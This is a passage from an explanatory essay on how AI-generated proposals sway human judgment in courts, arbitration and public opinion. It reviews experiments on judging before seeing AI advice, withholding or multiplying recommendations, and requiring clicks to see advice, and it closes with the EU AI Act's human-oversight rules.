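In the third row, the AI and the public agree at the end. A developer who checked the model against a new survey would find no bias, because the public's views have moved to match the model's. To detect the change, the developer would need a record of what people thought before the first round. The fourth row is the most troubling, but it assumes that every round of training leans in the same direction. Nobody has measured this loop in a deployed system, and people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival models, which should slow any drift.

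The loop can also narrow the range of opinions. When a shared figure draws people's answers closer together, a model that learns from those answers will underestimate how much people differ. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) cites research warning of a related problem, in which models trained on AI-generated text produce an ever narrower range of ideas.

### The lack of an untouched opinion

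All of this uses people's unaided opinions as the baseline, and Revel and Pénigaud doubt that those opinions deserve that status. Pollsters choose the questions and the permitted answers. The sponsors of a citizens' assembly select its experts and usually decide what problem it will discuss. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists apart from the procedures used to find it, only more or less reasonable representations of it. An AI summary of freely written opinions might even depend less on a sponsor's framing than a multiple-choice poll does.

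This reply is strongest where a model's biases differ from the public's, but training on the public's own writing makes such a difference less likely. Suppose that unaided people share an error of 20 because they have all heard the issue framed in the same misleading way, while each person's total error is still 40. The average of 100 unaided answers then has an error of about 20, instead of the 4 it would have if their errors were independent. If everyone puts a weight of 0.8 on an AI figure whose own error of 20 is unrelated to theirs, the error of the average falls to about 16.5. If the AI learned the same misleading framing from its training texts, the error stays at about 20.

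It also matters how many different sources frame a question. When ten polling firms word a question in ten ways, readers can notice that the wording changes the answer. If all ten used similar models to draft their questions and summarise the replies, their results might agree because of the shared framing rather than because the public holds those views.

An experiment that assigns drafts at random also doesn't require members to have opinions untouched by television, party loyalty or the wording of the question. If groups that see draft A endorse one policy and groups that see draft B endorse another, the drafts caused the difference, whatever shaped the members' views beforehand. It would be hard to defend describing either policy as what the groups value, at least without mentioning the other.

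Revel and Pénigaud would let AI summaries guide public debate but not make binding decisions, partly because citizens can't see how a language model weighed their words or hold it to account. That distinction is harder to maintain when AI-written statements are used to train models, because a statement with no legal force can still determine how a widely used model answers questions, without anybody voting to adopt it. Revel and Pénigaud also mention proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI systems with human values. In a simulated assembly, citizens don't write down their opinions before the AI produces its text or criticise the draft afterwards.

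## Ways to order, word or withhold AI proposals

The dispute service could show everyone the 18,000-dollar figure later instead of at the start, present it differently, offer several figures or withhold it. Many of these changes make people follow the AI less, but that is an improvement only if they resist bad proposals more than good ones, which is hard to achieve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), researchers varied how finely they broke down an AI system's advice and whether they explained it. The advice was right 75 percent of the time. The changes affected how often participants followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice.

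### Judging first and seeing the AI second

An arbitrator who has to write down a figure before opening the AI's draft can't read the file with the draft's figure of 18,000 in mind. Green and Chen tested this order in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) with 1,156 online workers who estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and 732 who estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases. Each prediction scored 1 minus its squared error, so a perfect score was 1.

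| Who predicted, and when | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's estimate with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who judged first: first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who judged first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Judging first gave the best human scores in both settings, though the advantage over seeing the estimate immediately was small. In the third row, people making their first prediction had the same information about the case as people who never saw the algorithm, yet they did much better. They had evidently learned from the estimates in earlier cases. Roughly 70 percent of their total improvement came before they saw the estimate for the current case.

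So a "first" judgment may not stay independent for long. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found a drawback to this kind of learning. Their algorithm never predicted zero risk. People working without it predicted zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who saw its estimate after every case almost stopped predicting zero, even in their first judgments. An arbitrator who has read hundreds of AI drafts might likewise write down a figure close to 18,000 before opening the next draft.

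*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affects professionals' diagnoses. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI system's assessment alongside the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnosis. The second group revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5 percent of those where they had disagreed with the AI.

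Judging first therefore weakened the AI's influence, but it did so whether the AI was right or wrong. The clearest figures concern findings that radiologists seldom dispute:

| Radiologists' accuracy | AI shown at once | Radiologist judged first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who judged first scored 2 points lower when the AI was right and 4 points higher when it was wrong. If those differences are real, judging first improves the overall score only when the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time, and this system was right 94 percent of the time across all findings. With 19 radiologists, the true threshold could be quite different. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average, but those who judged first found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed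 with the AI.

Pathology experts moved much further in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In their final answers, they gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. One possible reason they moved further than the radiologists is that a percentage can be adjusted slightly, whereas a radiologist who has ruled out a finding must either reverse the diagnosis or keep it. An arbitrator choosing a sum of money can also make small adjustments.

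What people have already read also affects how much an AI summary sways them. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans rated products sold on Amazon after reading the product description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading whichever they had not yet seen. Everyone had therefore given a rating before seeing the AI summary, yet it moved ratings by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and by 0.39 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

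A court or dispute service that copies this procedure should therefore make sure the arbitrator both reads the evidence and writes down a number before seeing the AI's draft. An arbitrator who hurriedly guesses 24,000 has followed the rule but may have few reasons to resist the AI's 18,000.

### Predictions without recommendations

A court could give judges an estimate of risk without advice to release or detain. The judge would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge who already sees the full risk score learns nothing new from a recommendation and can only become more afraid to depart from it.

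The radiology experiment offers some evidence on how much a recommendation adds. The AI system displayed its confidence in every finding as a percentage and put a red triangle beside those at 60 percent or above. Confidence levels of 59 and 60 percent differ little, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at 60 percent suggests that the triangle itself had an effect. Fogliato and colleagues estimate a jump of 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw everything at once and 11 points among those who judged first.

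The triangle can't explain most of that second jump. After seeing the AI's assessment, the radiologists who had judged first added only 47 of the findings it flagged, about 4 percent. The findings just above the line may have been easier to see in the X-rays. The difference of about 13 points between the two groups is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect. That effect came mostly from findings that posed no immediate danger to the animal, perhaps because radiologists took more care over the dangerous ones.

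Even without an explicit recommendation, people may infer one, since they can read a high score as advice. In the kitchen dispute, "a court would probably award 18,000" is formally a prediction, but both parties could easily hear it as "settle for 18,000".

Omitting recommendations also deprives institutions of a way to change decisions. Kentucky's legislature used recommendations to ask judges for more lenient bail, which the scores alone had not achieved. If a county dropped the recommendations, its judges might regain their independence but also return to their habit of requiring money bail.

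### Staying silent when the algorithm is unsure

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a program that sometimes says "don't know". Take their example in which the judge and the program each see one of two numbers. Suppose the program declines to recommend anything when its number is in the middle third of the range, and the judge has no extra fear of blame in those cases. If a needless detention again costs 1 and a bad release costs 2, the average cost per defendant works out as follows:

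| What the program does | No extra losses | Both extra losses = 1 | Both extra losses = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends release or jail | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.290 |
| Says "don't know" in the middle third | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.166 |
| Saving | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.124 |

Even a judge with no fear of blame benefits, because the judge can infer from "don't know" that the program's number is neither high nor low. The benefit more than doubles when the extra losses are large, since the judge can decide a third of the cases without worrying about contradicting the program.

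They also argue that silence can help even when it takes information away. In another example, the judge sees the program's exact number, and the chance of trouble is the average of the two numbers. Both mistakes carry a loss of 1. The judge reads any program number above 0.5 as advice to jail, and feels an extra loss of 1 if a release against that advice goes wrong. Fear of blame then adds about 0.0154 per defendant to the loss from the judge's mistakes. If the program hides its number whenever it is between one third and two thirds, the added loss falls by half, to 0.0077.

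A judge learns almost the same thing about a defendant from a score of 0.51 as from 0.49, but one looks like advice to jail and the other doesn't. Hiding both loses little information and removes the apparent advice. A judge who felt no pressure to follow that advice would do slightly worse with the numbers hidden, by 0.0015 per defendant. So the case for hiding them depends on how much judges fear blame, and on whether a judge who releases someone avoids blame when the program shows no number.

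Noti and Chen tested a different rule for withholding advice, with 1,096 online workers who each judged 50 defendants. After the worker made a prediction, the algorithm's figure was shown only if a second program estimated that seeing it was likely to improve the prediction, which happened in 37 percent of cases. Workers who received this selective advice scored 0.781, compared with 0.770 for those who always saw the figure after judging and 0.719 for those who never saw it. Workers who saw the figure in randomly chosen cases scored 0.755, so the choice of cases matters.

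People also followed the advice much more closely when they saw it less often. The average weight on advice was 0.81 with selective advice and 0.32 with constant advice. Averaged over all cases, including those with no advice, the weight under selective advice was about 0.30, so the algorithm had about the same overall influence, concentrated in fewer cases. This is welcome if the algorithm chooses the right cases, but it makes people more vulnerable to its mistakes in the cases where it advises. In this experiment, its choice about whether to advise was right 74 percent of the time.

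Selective advice also changed the kinds of mistakes workers made. When Noti and Chen counted every prediction above 30 percent as "high risk", workers with selective advice wrongly flagged 23 percent of harmless defendants, compared with 38 percent under constant advice. But they missed 51 percent of those who went on to cause trouble, compared with 42 percent. At that cut-off, someone who considers a missed risk more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer constant advice. Choosing when to withhold advice can thus favour one set of values over another, even though the program never recommends anything.

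How people respond when an AI withholds advice may also depend on how knowledgeable they feel. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI system that advised either every time or only sometimes. When the advice came only sometimes, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of it, apparently because they found it less tiring to compare with their own views, while people who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

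The researchers had told participants that the system advised selectively, but they chose at random when to withhold advice and kept its quality the same. The self-rated experts therefore gave the system more credence without good reason. Judges and arbitrators presumably think of themselves as experts, so if a court withheld some AI proposals to protect their independence, they might become more willing to accept the rest.

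Noti and Chen's method has a more basic problem in disputes about fairness, because it relies on known outcomes. Their second program learned when to give advice from 6,250 predictions about 500 defendants, and the researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do. Nobody has such a record of what builders deserved. A dispute service could still withhold a proposal when its own estimates vary widely, or when the answer depends on a value judgment such as how much rudeness should count, but it couldn't check from outcomes whether it had chosen those cases well.

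### Several proposals in place of one

If people treat a single figure as the measure of what is fair, the service could offer several figures. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested a version of this with 348 people, who predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then made a final decision. Each system was right 70 percent of the time.

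Three advisers led to more accurate decisions than one, but five were no better than three. Agreement among the advisers made participants rely on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left participants confused.

Some deference to a unanimous panel makes sense. If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, all three are right in 34.3 percent of cases and all wrong in 2.7 percent, so a unanimous verdict is right about 93 percent of the time. But Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were simple models trained on the same data, and commercial language models share some biases. If all three advisers always made the same mistakes, their agreement would be no more reliable than one adviser's opinion, although it would look far more convincing.

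In the kitchen dispute, the service could instead produce two opposed drafts, one making the best case for 15,000 and the other for 21,000. Neither would look like the neutral answer. An arbitrator who preferred one would have to say why, and would find objections to it in the other. Courts already do something similar when they hear a lawyer for each side.

The likely weakness of offering two drafts is that their midpoint becomes the new focal point. Drafts at 15,000 and 21,000 may draw the parties to 18,000, and drafts at 18,000 and 30,000 would move the focal point to 24,000. Whoever decides how far apart the drafts are would then have as much influence as someone who names a single figure. If the parties do ignore the midpoint, the service loses one of the main attractions of a single proposal, which is giving two stubborn people somewhere to stop. Tsuchiya and Baba's panels can't show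 which would happen, because they made predictions that had right answers. Researchers could assign pairs of drafts with different midpoints and check whether the settlements followed.

### One click away or on the screen

A gentler measure is to make people ask for the AI's answer. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that began as a British government unit, tested this in August 2025 with a chatbot called Pip, which ran on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results from 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, whom it divided at random into four groups:

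| Group | Access to the chatbot | Share who finished attentively |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 94% |
| Click | Could open a chat under each question | 83% |
| Shown | Had to use the chatbot before answering | 70% |
| Reflective | As in "Shown", but the chatbot asked questions and gave no answers | 65% |

BIT's summary describes the advice in the "Shown" group as displayed by default, but according to the account of the method, participants had to message the chatbot at least once before they could answer. This requirement is more forceful than a default, which people can ignore.

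In the anchoring task, BIT showed participants either 100 or 50,000 and told them the number was random. Participants said whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was higher or lower, and then estimated it. The true figure is about 9,900. Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher among those who saw 50,000 than among those who saw 100. The gap was roughly 9,600 in the "Click" group and about 2,000 in the "Shown" group. The reflective chatbot made no statistically clear difference to the gap.

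The random number in the question acted as an anchor, and the AI's answer mostly displaced it. Among people given the low number, the typical estimate was roughly 600 without AI and nearly 9,000 in the "Shown" group, which is close to the truth. This was a real benefit, but people may have exchanged a bad anchor for a good one without thinking any harder about births. BIT didn't make the chatbot give a wrong answer, so we can't tell whether people would have followed one as readily. The experiment does suggest that an extra click reduces an AI system's influence, and therefore reduces accuracy when the AI is right.

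The moral task used both the footbridge dilemma and the milder version, in which someone diverts the trolley. Without AI, approval of diverting the trolley was about 71 percentage points higher than approval of pushing the man. The reflective chatbot narrowed that gap by about 14 points. The chatbots free to give a recommendation had no statistically clear effect on the gap.

BIT suggests that the reflective chatbot's questions led people to notice the similarity between the two cases and answer more consistently. That explanation works only if people had both cases in mind. BIT's text describes people who answered the diversion question first, but its regression table seems to compare people by which question they saw first, when they would have had no earlier answer to be consistent with. Either way, a chatbot that recommends nothing can still change moral judgments, so replacing answers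 with questions doesn't make an AI system neutral.

The "Shown" chatbot had mixed effects on other tasks. It made people less likely to stick with an expensive hotel booking just because they had already paid for it. But when BIT added an obviously inferior magazine subscription to make a more expensive one look attractive, the chatbot led more people to choose the more expensive one. When BIT removed the chatbot and gave everyone two new problems of these kinds, it found no significant differences between the groups.

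All these comparisons have a serious weakness, because many more people gave up in the groups that had to use the chatbot. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. BIT calculated that, under the least favourable assumptions about the dropouts, some of the effects could shrink a great deal or even reverse. Forcing people to consult an AI system also has practical drawbacks. More of them gave up, the median completion time rose from about 6 minutes to nearly 10, and staff in a busy court might look for ways around the requirement.

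### A figure that neither side has seen

A mediator can also use an AI figure without showing it to anyone. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes the mediation in which the parties agreed in advance to accept a number from ChatGPT. A landlord was claiming 550,000 dollars from the guarantor of a lease, who refused to pay more than 120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, privately asked ChatGPT what sum to propose, and it suggested 275,000. Sankary thought the guarantor would not pay that much, so he withheld the figure and asked both sides' lawyers whether their clients would accept ChatGPT's number, unseen, if they failed to agree on one themselves. They said yes, resumed bargaining and settled at 270,000. They learned ChatGPT's figure only after signing, and both sides remained satisfied.

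An undisclosed number can't anchor the parties, and neither side has to justify departing from it. But it can still push both of them to settle. Once the landlord and the guarantor had agreed to the arrangement, ChatGPT's number was a default in the strict sense, since it would take effect if they did nothing. The landlord had to consider that it might be 150,000, and the guarantor that it might be 500,000. Two people who dislike that gamble have a reason to agree on a figure in between. Dickinson and Hunnicutt made a similar point about arbitration, where revealing the likely decision can remove the uncertainty that makes people settle.

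Two sides with lawyers accepted the arrangement and reached a deal, so it is at least possible. But they might have settled the next morning anyway, so the anecdote doesn't show that the hidden figure caused the deal. The settlement's closeness to ChatGPT's figure also proves little. If every sum between 120,000 and 550,000 had been equally likely, the chance of settling within 5,000 of that figure would have been only about 2 percent, but people retell stories because of such coincidences and rarely write about mediations that stay deadlocked. Both numbers may also reflect what the claim was worth. And Sankary knew the figure while the parties were bargaining, so he could have steered them towards it without meaning to.

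Harvard's Program on Negotiation says the parties settled because they did not want to leave the decision to ChatGPT. If so, the method may work less well as people come to trust AI, because letting it decide will seem less risky. And if bargaining fails, both sides are bound by a figure that neither has had a chance to question. Researchers could test the method by giving some pairs a hidden fallback figure, some a visible one and some none, and by keeping the figure from the mediator as well.

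### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people in charge can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that help courts research facts and apply the law, and similar systems in out-of-court dispute resolution. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output ("automation bias"), especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

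The article doesn't prescribe any of the measures described here, such as judging first or withholding weak recommendations. Awareness alone may do little to reduce bias. Most of the German lawyers who rolled dice said the number was irrelevant but were influenced by it anyway, and Wang and colleagues' participants underestimated the effect of the AI summaries. A court could train its judges about automation bias and still end up with nominal oversight.

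The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as those in courts. Whether Article 14 already binds the makers of a court's AI system depends on whether that postponement was adopted.
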